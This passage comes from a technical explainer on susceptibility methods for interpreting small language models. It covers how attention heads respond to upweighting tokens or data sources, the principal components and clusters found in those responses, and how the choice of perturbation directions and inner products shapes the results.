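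An experiment outside language shows how misleading a total can be. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a 15-million-parameter transformer on 16-by-16 grids of occupied and empty sites. Every grid contained a connected path of occupied sites from bottom to top. The grids varied in density, the probability that a site is occupied before grids without a path are discarded.

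The transformer predicts the sites one at a time, starting from the bottom row. At most sites, a path can exist whether the site is occupied or empty, and these sites account for most of the loss. A minority are critical, meaning they must be occupied for a path to exist, given the sites the model has already seen. Hitchcock and colleagues measured how the average loss at each density responds to a slight increase in density. They then calculated how much of this response came from predictions at critical sites.

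The total response was negative at densities below about 0.475, the middle of the training range, and positive above it. It shrank toward zero at all densities as training went on. Hitchcock and colleagues interpret this as the model gradually fitting the whole range of densities, which has little to do with paths. The part from critical sites, however, was positive at every density and larger at low densities. They took this to mean that paths are easier to learn from sparse grids. When they retrained the model with more sparse grids, it did learn to produce paths sooner.

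They could separate the two parts because they knew in advance which sites were critical. Nobody has a comparable list for the tokens in a web page or a court opinion. Researchers can average over a category they define themselves, such as closing brackets or repeated sequences, but the result then depends on whether the category matches a distinction the model makes.

### What averaging gains

Single-token estimates are noisy because Baker and colleagues had only 400 draws for each. Even if all 400 were independent, an observed correlation between a token's loss and a head's excess loss would need to reach about 0.1 for us to confidently distinguish it from zero. Successive SGLD draws resemble each other, so the real threshold is higher.

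Averaging over many tokens helps because chance correlations differ from token to token and partly cancel. But every token's loss is computed with the same sampled weights, so if those weights are unrepresentative, all the estimates share the resulting error. More draws or more chains can reduce this error, but adding more tokens can't remove it.

Developers can also control sources more directly than single tokens. People who assemble training data usually choose how many GitHub files, court opinions or web pages to include. They can't add a file's closing brackets without the code around them. They can reweight individual tokens in the loss, but this is less common than changing the mixture. If a developer wants to know how a head would respond to slightly more code, the answer should include the cancellation between tokens, because the added code contains both the positive and the negative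 tokens.

The identity also makes a table of per-token values reusable. Averaging over the tokens in one document gives the response to upweighting that document, and averaging over the tokens in Python files gives the response to adding more Python. For a probe made of 70 per cent code and 30 per cent legal text, the response is 0.7 times the code response plus 0.3 times the legal response. These calculations need no further sampling if the table includes enough tokens of the relevant kind. Responses add in this way only for small changes to the training data.

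## What structure appears when thousands of single tokens are used as perturbations?

Baker and colleagues drew 20,000 tokens at random from each of the thirteen sources, 260,000 in all, and recorded how every attention head of the 3-million-parameter model responds to upweighting each token. These responses form a matrix with one row per token and one column per head. Because the matrix is too large to read line by line, they searched it for a few patterns that account for most of its variation.

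### The main patterns in the response matrix

Baker and colleagues analysed the two layers separately, so each matrix has eight columns. They first standardised each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that heads with large values would not dominate. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the eight columns that varies most from token to token, called the first component. Each later component, up to the eighth, is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all earlier ones. A component's weights, or loadings, show which heads take part in it, and its value for a token is that token's score.

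| Component | Variance in layer 0 | Variance in layer 1 | Reading by Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word segmentation |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Induction circuit |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Bracket matching |

To interpret the components, the researchers defined six categories of token: word starts (a space followed by letters), word parts, word ends, spacing, closing brackets and similar delimiters, and induction patterns. A token belongs to the last category if it and the token before it occurred as a pair earlier in the text, and it follows that token at most 5 per cent of the time in general. For each component, they took the tokens with the most extreme scores and counted how many fell into each category.

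The first component loads roughly equally on all heads, so a token's score is close to its average susceptibility. Scores are generally positive for word ends, induction patterns and closing delimiters, and negative for word starts and spaces. Baker and colleagues suggest that this reflects the model's ability to find word boundaries.

On the second component, word ends have positive scores and induction patterns have negative ones. The loadings are positive for the two previous-token heads (0:1 and 0:4), the current-token head (0:5) and the two induction heads (1:6 and 1:7), and negative for all the others. Baker and colleagues conclude that these five heads, which they call the induction circuit, express induction patterns and suppress word ends, while the remaining heads do the opposite.

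Closing delimiters have strongly negative scores on the third component. Five heads have positive loadings, including 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5, the three that ablations had linked to brackets. Another is 1:4, whose role is unclear, but it seems to help with the slashes in web addresses, which are a little like brackets. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this match is looser than the one for induction.

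### How well the readings hold up

The induction result has the best support. There are 56 ways to choose three heads out of eight and 28 ways to choose two, so a random split would rarely match the earlier labels in both layers. Baker and colleagues also found the match in three further training runs, in which different heads have those labels. In the fourth run, for example, the induction heads are 1:1 and 1:3.

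They also analysed source-level responses at 29 points in training. The second component, which explained 10.76 per cent of the variance, again separated the six multigram heads of layer 1 from the induction heads. In layer 0, however, it strongly distinguished only head 0:1. Source-level responses are averages of per-token ones, so this check is not fully independent.

The second component explains 39 per cent of the variance left over by the first in layer 0 and 45 per cent in layer 1, so it is the largest pattern that distinguishes the heads from one another, even though its share of the total variance is tiny. The third component stands out much less, explaining only about one and a half times the average for the third to eighth components in both layers.

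A more serious weakness is that the neat split depends on analysing the layers separately. When *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) put all sixteen heads in one matrix, the second component had broadly positive loadings in layer 0 and negative ones in layer 1. The previous-token and current-token heads had the largest positive loadings, and the induction heads had the negative loadings closest to zero. The circuit's heads still stand out within their layers, but they no longer share a sign.

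The match also requires counting head 0:5 as part of the circuit. The standard account of induction needs only a previous-token head and an induction head, and the earlier work left the role of 0:5 unclear. The head's positive loading could therefore be new evidence about what it does, but it can't confirm an earlier finding.

"Express" is relative here too. In patent text, the layer-1 multigram heads have higher susceptibilities on induction tokens than on tokens in general, which indicates suppression. Head 1:6 shows a smaller increase in the same direction, even though it is an induction head. The second component therefore shows only that 1:6 suppresses the pattern less than its neighbours do, not that it expresses the pattern.

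Baker and colleagues repeated the analysis with ten random draws of 20,000 tokens per source. The loadings and category percentages changed little, so they are not due to an unlucky choice of tokens. The repeats don't test for errors in the sampled weights, because only the tokens differed between draws.

The categories also limit the analysis, because the researchers chose them in advance and a component can only receive a name from that list. Even the clearest cases are mixed. In the combined analysis of both layers, word starts make up 30.2 per cent of the 1 per cent of tokens with the most negative scores on the first component. *Patterning* tests the second component more directly by retraining the model on data reweighted along it.

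### What produces the uniform component?

A pattern that all heads share says little about any one of them. It may mean that the heads really do respond alike, or that their estimates have an ingredient in common. None of these papers examines the second possibility, but the rearranged form of the estimator, with its separate term from the full-network samples, does contain such an ingredient. For token i and head j, it reads

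X_ij = −C_ij + m_j(F_i − H_ij)

C_ij is the head-only covariance, and m_j is the head's mean excess loss. F_i is the token's mean loss minus the mean training loss in the full-network samples, and H_ij is the same difference in the head-only samples.

Moving one head's weights usually changes a token's loss much less than moving all the weights does. H_ij should therefore stay close to its value at the trained weights, b_i. With G_i = F_i − b_i, this gives

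X_ij ≈ −C_ij + m_j G_i

G_i measures how much more the token's loss rises than the average loss when the whole network is disturbed. It is the same for every head j.

Suppose that m_j G_i were the only term. The standard deviation of column j would then be m_j times the standard deviation of G (m_j is positive if the trained weights are near a minimum). Standardising would turn every column into

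(G_i − mean of G) ÷ (standard deviation of G)

All eight columns would be identical. The first component would explain 100 per cent of the variance, with equal loadings, whatever the heads did.

The real columns also contain the heads' own terms, −C_ij. If these are uncorrelated with each other and with G, and the shared term makes up a fraction r of each column's variance, any two columns have a correlation of r. The first component then explains (1 + 7r)/8 of the variance. The observed shares correspond to r = 0.947 in layer 0 and r = 0.990 in layer 1. The shared term would need a standard deviation about 4 times that of the heads' own terms in layer 0, and about 10 times in layer 1, to produce the whole uniform component.

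Ratios of this size are possible in a version of the earlier one-weight network that has sixteen weights, one for each head, all with variance 0.1. The training loss is half the sum of their squares, and one token's loss is three times the training loss. A head's own term for this token is −0.01, as before, but the shared term is +0.075, seven and a half times as large, so the total is +0.065. The head's weight raises the token's loss and the training loss together, a pattern Baker and colleagues call expression, but the other fifteen weights make the total positive, which would indicate suppression.

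If something similar happens in the real model, a high score on the first component means that a token's loss rises more than most when the whole network is disturbed. The most extreme tokens fit this description. Across many heads and sources, the highest susceptibilities belong to tokens such as "ength" after "wavel" and `://` after "http". A trained model predicts these with near certainty, so a disturbance can raise their loss a lot. The lowest values include lone spaces and common words such as "and" and "of", which a disturbed model could still predict fairly well from their frequency alone.

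If a simple version of this explanation were right, susceptibility would tend to fall as a token's ordinary loss rises, because tokens that the model predicts with near certainty have a low loss. Baker and colleagues found very little correlation between susceptibility and loss, which is evidence against that version. But spaces within indentation are also easy to predict, and they lie at the opposite end of the first component, which would weaken any such correlation.

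The way the first component develops during training also casts doubt on the word-segmentation reading. Wang and colleagues found that this component of the combined matrix already explained 98.81 per cent of the variance at step 900, compared with 95.19 per cent at the end of training. At step 900, word starts and word ends were not yet clearly separated. A dominant uniform component therefore appears before the word-segmentation pattern it is named after.

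A comparison in *Towards Spectroscopy* supports the same conclusion. For Pythia-14M, the first component explains 71 per cent of the variance across 32 components of the network. When the researchers replaced the localised posterior with plain Gaussian noise, which doesn't depend on the loss, the share rose to 87 per cent. A large uniform component evidently doesn't require a sampling method that follows the shape of the loss.

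The shared term therefore plausibly produces much of the uniform component, but the published figures can't show how much. Correlating G_i with the tokens' scores on the first component, using the full-network samples that the method already requires, would check this directly. The shared term belongs in the susceptibility by definition, but it carries no information about how the heads differ.

The second component is less vulnerable to this problem because its scores are uncorrelated with those of the first. A shared profile that the first component captures can't also produce the contrast between induction heads and the rest. The uniform component may also help explain why per-token susceptibilities showed negligible correlation with ablation scores, even though the two methods group the heads similarly. Almost all of a head's variation belongs to the shared pattern, so we can learn little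 from the raw comparison about the part specific to that head.

### Maps of the tokens during training

Wang and colleagues also mapped the per-token responses with UMAP, an algorithm that arranges points in two or three dimensions so that close neighbours mostly stay close. Each point is a token in context, placed according to its susceptibilities for all sixteen heads. Because UMAP can distort long distances and differences in density, the researchers varied the number of neighbours it uses from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any feature that did not appear at every setting.

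The map at the end of training, which Wang and colleagues call the "rainbow serpent", is long and thin because the uniform component dominates. Different categories of token form coloured stripes along its length, with word ends on one side and induction patterns on the other. The stripes are absent at step 9,000 and obvious by step 17,500, and over that period the second component's share of the variance among induction tokens rises from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent. According to earlier measurements of attention patterns, most of the growth of the induction heads happened in the same period, so the timing supports the induction interpretation regardless of how the map looks.

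The maps also showed a structure the researchers were not looking for. By step 9,000, some of the spacing tokens had formed a separate island, which later rejoined the main body as a "spacing fin". The fin consists of spaces and line breaks that follow other spacing tokens. Those farther out along it tend to follow longer runs, and a few follow hundreds of spaces. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to count spacing tokens, probably using many heads.

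They have no account of how such a counter would work, and the fin alone doesn't establish that one exists. Another space may become more likely as a run of spaces gets longer, so a model that grows more confident in that prediction could produce the same gradient without keeping a count. The prominence of the fin also depends on the tokenizer, which often treats spaces as separate tokens.

The spacing fin would have been harder to find with principal components. In a plot of the first three, its tokens sit in the middle of a dense cluster, so they must separate along the fourth component or beyond. All four training runs have a spacing fin and a similar overall arrangement of categories, but the stage at which spacing tokens break away appears in only two.

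### Hundreds of clusters in Pythia-14M

*Towards Spectroscopy* replaces the short list of categories with groups found by an algorithm. The researchers sampled 60,000 tokens from each of thirteen sources, 780,000 in all, and measured the responses of 32 components of Pythia-14M. They standardised each component's responses, then subtracted each token's mean across components, which in effect removes the part of the response that all components share. The clusters therefore depend on how a token's effects differ between components.

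They then connected each token to the 45 tokens with the most similar responses, giving closer neighbours stronger connections. The conductance of a group is the share of its total connection strength that goes to tokens outside it, so a value of 0.1 means that 90 per cent stays within the group. To find groups, the algorithm starts from a random token and ranks nearby tokens by how often a random walk that keeps returning to the start would visit them. It cuts the ranking at the point where the tokens above it form the group with the lowest conductance. It then removes that group and starts again from another token.

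The algorithm discards a group if the cut includes nearly all the ranked tokens, because this means the starting point was in a dense region with no clear boundary. It also discards groups of fewer than 20 tokens. This left 510 clusters averaging 976 tokens each, or about 500,000 of the 780,000 tokens.

Different uses of the same token sometimes fall into different clusters. Asterisks that mean multiplication are separated from asterisks that mark italics, and "00" in a time of day is separated from "00" in a hexadecimal number. Some clusters also group different tokens. One contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, and another contains the letters h, u, y, o and w used as variables after a multiplication sign.

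Many clusters cut across sources, while others belong to just one:

| Next token | Context | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| `://` | After "http" or "https" | Hacker News, Stack Exchange, Enron emails |
| Question mark | End of a sentence | Hacker News, Stack Exchange, Enron emails, web pages |
| Dollar sign | Start of a LaTeX formula | arXiv papers, Stack Exchange |
| Comma | After "ECT" in a list of email addresses | Enron emails |
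| "Invention" | After "Field of the" | Patents |
| "closest" | After "the" | Mathematics problems |
| "16" | After "DSP" in a function name | GitHub code |

The language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the cluster descriptions, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. They also examined 30 random clusters in more detail and found that, in most of them, a single theme described over 90 per cent of the tokens.

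A cluster can have a coherent theme without being important to the model. The "DSP16" cluster, for example, may come from a single software project. Many clusters come from mathematics problems, partly because a program generated the problems from a few templates and partly because the sample contains as many tokens from them as from web pages. The researchers use a theory of modes to relate the clusters to recurring patterns in the data distribution, but they can't observe the modes directly.

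A comparison with Gaussian noise provides some evidence that the method picks up more than the identity of the next token. When noise replaced the posterior, the same algorithm found 288 clusters with an average size of 567. Opening and closing quotation marks formed separate clusters with the posterior but not with noise. The noise clusters also contained a less varied mix of tokens.

### Comparison with sparse autoencoders and larger models

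A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many features respond to a recognisable kind of text. If these features and the susceptibility clusters group tokens similarly, the clusters are less likely to be an artifact of one method.

No suitable autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so the researchers used ones for Pythia-70M, with 32,768 features in each of three layers. They sampled up to 30 contexts per cluster and looked at a window of about 60 tokens around each target. A feature matched a cluster if its activation on the target was in the top 10 per cent for the window in at least 80 per cent of these contexts. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8 per cent) had a match. Most matching features were active on fewer than 5 per cent of tokens from randomly chosen other clusters.

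The match between clusters and features is looser than the figure of one half implies, because four separate clusters of the word "and" all match the same feature, as do four clusters of the pronoun "I". The autoencoder confirms that these tokens belong together, but not that they divide into four clusters. The comparison with random clusters doesn't test those divisions either, because most random clusters contain a mix of different words. A stricter test would check whether a feature distinguishes asterisks used for multiplication from asterisks used for italics.

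The clusters also persist to some extent in larger models. The researchers measured responses to the same tokens in five models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The original clusters had a conductance well below 1 in every model, compared with about 1 for random sets of tokens. Random sets are a weak baseline, however, because many clusters consist almost entirely of one token. Comparing those clusters with random sets of the same token would test whether the larger models preserve distinctions between its uses.

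Running the clustering algorithm from scratch on the larger models gave fewer clusters:

| Size of model (parameters) | Clusters | Components measured |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 510 | 32 |
| 31 million | 358 | 56 |
| 70 million | 254 | 56 |
| 160 million | 311 | 158 |
| 410 million | 241 | 410 |
| 1.4 billion | 249 | 410 |

Almost all of these clusters were interpretable, but most repeated patterns already found in Pythia-14M. The researchers suggest that sampling is harder in larger networks, that distances become noisier with more components, and that a model sensitive to more patterns may have less sharply separated clusters. So far the method has recovered less structure from the more capable models, and the results don't show whether this is due to the models or the measurements.

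## How does the choice of perturbation directions change the interpretation?

Researchers choose the probes that form the rows of a response matrix. If they use whole sources instead of single tokens as probes, they get a different matrix from the same network, and its leading principal components may differ too. Linear algebra shows which conclusions still hold after this change.

### One map from data changes to responses

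A small change to the training data takes probability from some tokens in context and gives it to others. Let z stand for a context together with its next token, and let d(z) be the change in its probability. These changes sum to zero, because the probabilities must still sum to 1. If χ(z) is a head's per-token susceptibility, the head's first-order response to the whole change is

Σ d(z) χ(z)

Doubling a change to the data doubles the response, and the response to two changes together is the sum of the separate responses. The calculation is therefore a linear map from data changes to one number per head.

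A token probe adds one unit of probability to z and removes one unit from the training distribution as a whole. A source probe is the change q' − q. The two probes differ only in their input, so *Patterning* uses one equation for both, dμ = χ dh, where h lists weights for either sources or tokens and μ lists the average observables. Elliott and Murfet add that linearity extends the definition to impossible changes, such as lowering the probability of a text that never occurs.

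Two sets of probes span the same changes if any change built from either set can also be built from the other. Both sets then give the same rank for the map, which is the number of independent ways the heads respond. They also give the same set of data changes that no head responds to, and the same set of response combinations that data changes can produce. The size of the entries, the principal components and the clusters can differ, because they also depend on how many probes of each kind there are and how large a step each takes.

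A change that leaves every response at zero may still affect the network, and other observables could respond to it. With 260,000 sampled tokens and only sixteen heads, there are very many ways to reweight the tokens without changing any head's average excess loss to first order.

Sampling error makes even the rank uncertain. Noise gives almost any estimated table the highest rank its dimensions allow, so researchers have to judge which patterns are larger than the noise. A pattern is easier to detect with probes that produce a large response, so the choice of probes also affects the estimated rank.

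### Three patterns and two heads

Suppose the training data contain three equally common patterns, and two heads, A and B, respond to them differently. The table also shows three sources that mix the patterns in different proportions.

| Probe | Share of pattern 1 | Share of pattern 2 | Share of pattern 3 | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Pattern 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
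| Pattern 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Source S | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Source T | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Source U | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | −1 | 1 |
| Training mixture | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Each source's response is the average of the pattern responses, weighted by each pattern's share of that source. For source T, head A's response is −2/6 + 1/6 + 2/3 = 0.5. On a graph of head A against head B, the three patterns are the corners of a triangle, the training mixture is at its centre, and every possible source lies inside the triangle or on its edge.

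When a researcher probes one pattern at a time, each head's responses have a variance of 2, and the covariance between the heads is −1. The principal components, scaled to unit length, are the contrast A − B, with a variance of 3, and the sum A + B, with a variance of 1. The contrast therefore explains 75 per cent of the total variance, which suggests that the heads have different functions.

With only sources S and T, the heads look identical because their responses are equal in both rows, and the sum explains all of the variance. S differs from the training mixture by (+1/6, +1/6, −1/3) and T by (−1/6, −1/6, +1/3), so they change the data mixture in opposite directions and span only one of the two dimensions spanned by the three patterns.

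Source U moves probability from pattern 2 to pattern 1, which separates the heads. Adding it to S and T restores the second direction, but the contrast now explains 57 per cent of the variance, down from 75. The rank is the same as with single patterns, but the principal components differ in size.

Evidence that two heads differ is therefore stronger than evidence that they are similar. A single probe is enough to show a difference if the heads' responses to it differ by more than the sampling error, but heads that respond alike to every probe tested might still respond differently to an untested one.

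### What thirteen sources can reveal

Thirteen sources span at most thirteen directions, or twelve if the training data were a blend of just those sources, because the shifts toward them, weighted by their shares, would then sum to zero. The main test model has sixteen heads, so at least three independent combinations of heads show no response to any of the source shifts. A table for one layer has only eight columns, which thirteen sufficiently varied sources could in principle separate. Pythia-410M has 384 heads, but thirteen sources could reveal at most thirteen independent ways of responding.

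The number of useful directions may be smaller still, because some sources resemble each other. Three of the thirteen sources that Baker and colleagues used are biomedical: PubMed abstracts, full-text articles from PubMed Central and grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. The shifts toward these three probably have much in common.

Repeated sources also affect the principal components. In the three-pattern example, suppose a corpus contains source S under two labels, so that S appears twice in a table with T and U. This adds no new direction, but the leading component changes from an even contrast between the heads to almost entirely head B. If the researcher standardises the columns first, the contrast remains the leading component, though its share falls from 57 to 52 per cent.

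Source labels record where text came from, which may have little to do with how a network processes it. The "GitHub" label covers program code, documentation and licence notices, and web text includes almost anything. A head that handles quotations could be relevant to court opinions, emails and web pages without being especially relevant to any one source.

Labels also depend on which data was convenient or legal to collect. Baker and colleagues started from a version of the Pile without its copyrighted parts, and left out several other sources that had too few rows to easily supply 100,000 samples. None of their thirteen sources consists of books or subtitles. Their token probes came from the same thirteen sources, so neither the source probes nor the token probes would be well suited to finding a head that specialised in fictional dialogue.

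The choice of observables raises a similar problem for the columns. In their reward-model study, Wang and colleagues measured responses either as three losses, one for each difficulty level in a benchmark, or as fifteen, one for each of five categories (such as chat, code and mathematics) within each level. A data change that lowers the loss on code and raises it on chat could leave all three losses unchanged but would show up in the fifteen.

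### Distance from the training mixture

Principal components give more weight to large entries, so Baker and colleagues' caution about comparing the size of responses to sources at different distances from the training data applies to them too. If source U were diluted with nine parts of ordinary training text, it would still separate the heads, but the responses to it would shrink from (−1, 1) to (−0.1, 0.1). In a table with S and T, the contrast between the heads would then explain 1.3 per cent of the variance instead of 57. Standardising the columns wouldn't help, because both heads' responses would still have the same variance.

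One remedy is to divide each row by its own size, so that every probe counts equally and only the pattern of response across heads remains. Dilution then makes no difference. But a weak response is largely noise, and dividing by its small size magnifies that noise. In the earlier measurements on web text, for example, the estimated response for head 0:0 was so close to zero that even its sign was doubtful. Scaling up such a row would give a nearly arbitrary pattern the same influence as a clear one.

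A second remedy is to scale each response by how far the probe moves the data. For small changes, a suitable length is

√(Σ d(z)²/q(z))

because the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the perturbed and original data, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are, is about h²/2 times the square of this length. By this measure, the shift toward source S has a length of 0.71 and the shift toward U has a length of 0.82. Diluting U tenfold reduces its length and its response tenfold, so their ratio doesn't change.

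This length is hard to estimate for real text because nobody knows the true probability of a long passage. It may also be a poor measure of what makes a source unusual. Suppose the text always reveals its source. If a source makes up a share s of the training data, each of its texts is 1/s times as common in the source as in the mixture, and the squared length is 1/s − 1. The length is about 2.1 for a source with an 18 per cent share and about 9.9 for a source with a 1 per cent share, even if the smaller source's language is ordinary.

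The scaling would then depend only on the source's share of the corpus. Real sources overlap more than this, especially over short contexts, but long contexts often reveal where a text came from. For a single token in context, the length is about 1/√q(z), which could be very large and is usually unknown. Scaling by divergence therefore works well in the three-pattern example but would be hard to apply to the language model experiments.

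### Equal samples and standardised tables

Baker and colleagues and *Towards Spectroscopy* both use equal samples from thirteen sources. Web text therefore makes up 7.7 per cent of the data in each study, compared with about 18 per cent of the Pile. Equal sampling gives small sources enough tokens to study, but the resulting components describe an artificial corpus in which all the sources are equally common.

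In the three-pattern example, sampling the patterns in the proportions 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 lowers the share of variance explained by the contrast between the heads from 75 to 60 per cent. The network and its response to each pattern don't change.

Unequal sampling also shifts the zero point when each head's mean is subtracted. Per-token susceptibilities average to zero over the training data, so subtracting the mean changes little if the tokens are a representative sample of that data. In the unequal sample above, each head's mean is 0.5, so subtracting it reduces the response to pattern 3 from 1 to 0.5. In real data, the subtraction could make a small positive value negative, which would change its interpretation from suppression to expression.

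Sampling affects clusters more abruptly. *Towards Spectroscopy* requires at least 20 tokens per cluster, so a use that occurs only ten times in the sample can't form its own cluster, however distinctive it is. Sampling in proportion to frequency would make uses from small sources more likely to fall below this minimum. The paper's theory of modes weights contexts by how often they occur, but its experiment samples each source equally, so the theory and the clusters emphasise different parts of the data.

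Standardising the columns gives every head the same variance and removes the effect of the unestimated density factor. If head B's responses in the example were ten times larger, head B would dominate the analysis, and the leading component would explain over 99 per cent of the variance. Standardising restores the 75 per cent contrast. However, Elliott and Murfet note that some differences in scale arise because some heads really do respond more strongly than others, and standardising removes these too. It also gives a head whose responses are almost entirely noise as much weight as any other.

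*Towards Spectroscopy* then subtracts each row's mean and describes this as equivalent to removing the first principal component, which is true only if that component has equal loadings on every part of the network. In the three-pattern example, the first component is the contrast and the second is the sum, so subtracting row means removes the second. The row for pattern 3 changes from (1, 1) to (0, 0), which makes a pattern that affects both heads look like one that affects neither. Row centring can also make an unaffected head appear to respond, as when a row of (0, 4) becomes (−2, 2).

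For Pythia-14M, the first component was large and shared widely across the network, so the approximation may be reasonable there. Row centring is useful for studying how the heads differ, but it discards information about what they have in common.

### Singular vectors depend on how changes are measured

Singular value decomposition breaks the linear map into pairs, each made of a pattern of data changes and the pattern of head responses it produces. The first pair has the largest response per unit of data change. The unit is defined by an inner product, a rule for calculating the lengths of changes and the angles between them.

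The most familiar rule squares each d(z) and adds the results to get the squared length of a change. This length depends on how finely the researcher divides the data. Suppose a change lowers the probability of pattern 1 by 0.01, which contributes 0.0001 to the squared length. If the researcher splits the pattern into two equally common halves, the probability of each half falls by 0.005, and together they contribute only 0.00005, so the same change to the same data appears shorter.

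The Fisher–Rao metric avoids this by dividing each squared change by the pattern's probability, as in the length defined earlier. *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017) gives the corresponding inner product of two changes as the sum of d₁(z)d₂(z)/q(z). Pattern 1 then contributes 0.0001 ÷ (1/3) = 0.0003, and its two halves also contribute 0.0003 in total. According to a theorem by Čencov, cited in *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients* (2024), this is the only metric, up to scale, that is invariant under sufficient statistics. This means that merging or splitting categories doesn't affect it as long as no relevant information is lost or gained.

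The way a researcher samples tokens implies an inner product on data changes. Let p(z) be the frequency of z in the sample, and write a data change as d(z) = p(z)f(z). If the squared length of d is Σ d(z)²/p(z), it equals the average of f² over the sample, and a head's response is the average of fχ. For any weighted sum of heads, the largest response to a unit-length change is the standard deviation of that sum across the sample. Finding the data change with the largest response is therefore equivalent to finding the first principal component.

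If the sample follows the training distribution, p equals q and principal component analysis uses the Fisher–Rao metric. Sampling equally from each source gives a different inner product, under which changes to oversampled text are shorter. The contrast in the three-pattern example explains 75 per cent of the variance under one inner product and 60 per cent under the other, and both figures are correct.

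Elliott and Murfet's 2026 primer uses the ordinary singular value decomposition and doesn't discuss which inner product is appropriate. To choose data changes, it uses the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, which finds the smallest change that brings the response as close as possible to a target. Which change is smallest also depends on the inner product, and the primer doesn't discuss that choice either.

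The choice of perturbation directions matters because the primer applies the pseudoinverse both to changes in probability and to weights on individual training examples. Suppose three patterns have frequencies 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and a head has susceptibilities of −1, 1 and 1. The ordinary pseudoinverse gives changes in the proportions −1 : 1 : 1 when applied directly to probabilities. These don't sum to zero, so they need a further correction to describe a valid data change. When applied to a representative batch of examples, it gives total changes for the three patterns in the proportions −2 : 1 : 1, which do sum to zero. The batch version uses the Fisher–Rao metric implicitly, because common patterns appear in the batch more often.

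The choice of directions can also change an intervention's side effects. Suppose a developer wants to raise head A's response by 0.03 and has no target for head B. The table omits the constant factor nβ because it doesn't affect the comparison.

| How the developer chooses the change | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change, with all patterns weighted equally | −0.010 | +0.005 | +0.005 | +0.03 | −0.015 |
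| Smallest change, with patterns weighted as in the unequal sample | −0.010 | +0.002 | +0.008 | +0.03 | −0.006 |
| Only shifts toward or away from S and T | −0.010 | −0.010 | +0.020 | +0.03 | +0.030 |

All three changes meet the target for head A, but head B falls in two cases and rises in the third. If the target were instead to raise A and lower B by equal amounts, sources S and T would be useless, and the pseudoinverse would give a change of zero.

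The scale of the probes also affects how reliable the pseudoinverse is. If an estimated singular value σ has an error of δ, its inverse has an error of about δ/σ², which can be very large when σ is small. Elliott and Murfet recommend ridge regularisation, which replaces 1/σ with σ/(σ² + λ), with λ > 0. With λ = 0.01, the inverse of a singular value of 1 barely changes, but the inverse of 0.1 falls from 10 to 5. This reduces noise, but it can also suppress a real contrast that looks weak only because the source that reveals it is close to the training mixture.

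The best inner product depends on the purpose. The Fisher–Rao metric is a sensible choice for describing responses to typical training text, although rare patterns then have little influence on the leading components. For comparing specialised kinds of text, equal-sized samples from each kind are better. If a developer planning a new training run cares more about the cost of obtaining each source, the length of a change should reflect that cost.

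Researchers can test how much their conclusions depend on these choices without sampling the model's weights again. They can reweight the rows of an existing token table to match each source's share of the training data, or leave out one source at a time, and then repeat the analysis. Baker and colleagues' ten repeat draws did not test this, because each draw sampled every source equally. If the contrast between the induction circuit and the other heads persisted under different weightings, it would be less likely to depend on treating all thirteen sources equally.

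## Can the data be perturbed along patterns instead of tokens or sources?

Tokens and sources are convenient directions for perturbing data, but a network may have learned regularities that match neither. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) derive directions from the text itself. Each direction, called a mode, links a pattern of contexts to a pattern of continuations.

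### Finding the modes

Imagine a table with one column for every context x and one row for every possible next token y, filled with the conditional probabilities q(y|x). To find the modes, multiply each column by √q(x), which gives common contexts more influence, and apply singular value decomposition. Each mode α has a singular value s_α, a weight v_α(x) for every context and a weight u_α(y) for every next token. Together the modes reproduce the table:

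q(y|x) = Σ s_α v_α(x) u_α(y)

The weights are scaled so that the squares of v_α average 1 over the training contexts and the squares of u_α sum to 1.

*Towards Spectroscopy* works through a tiny example with three equally common contexts, all ending in a full stop. A capitalised word always follows context C, a newline always follows context N, and either can follow context E. If the two are equally likely after E, the modes are:

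| Context | Probability of capitalised word | Probability of newline | Weight in uniform mode | Weight in contrast mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.22 |
| N | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.22 |
| E | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

The uniform mode has a singular value of 0.71 and gives both continuations a weight of 0.71, so it contributes 0.71 × 1 × 0.71 = 0.5 to every probability in the table. The contrast mode has a singular value of 0.58 and gives the capitalised word a weight of 0.71 and the newline a weight of −0.71. After C, it adds 0.5 to the probability of a capitalised word and subtracts 0.5 from the probability of a newline. After N it does the reverse, and after E it changes nothing.

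Context E has no weight in the second mode, however its continuations are split, but the modes' names fit only if the split is fairly even. If a capitalised word followed E nine times in ten, the capitalised word would have a weight of 0.99 in the first mode and the newline 0.11. In the second mode, their weights would be 0.11 and −0.99, so that mode would be almost entirely about newlines.

Chen and Murfet's simplest case is an "absolute bigram", a context that is always followed by the same token, where that token never follows any other context. Each such pair has its own mode, with singular value √q(x), and perturbing the data along this mode is the same as upweighting the token.

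We can write down the response to a mode as a covariance, but most modes don't correspond to a change that anyone could make to the training data. The probabilities after each context must sum to 1, so raising some means lowering others. The uniform mode breaks this constraint because it raises both continuations at once. The contrast mode keeps the sum at 1, but it can't be strengthened because a capitalised word already has a probability of 1 after C.

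### Why similar tokens should cluster

*Towards Spectroscopy* expresses the response to a single token as a weighted sum of responses to modes:

χ_xy = Σ v_α(x) u_β(y) χ_αβ − χ̄

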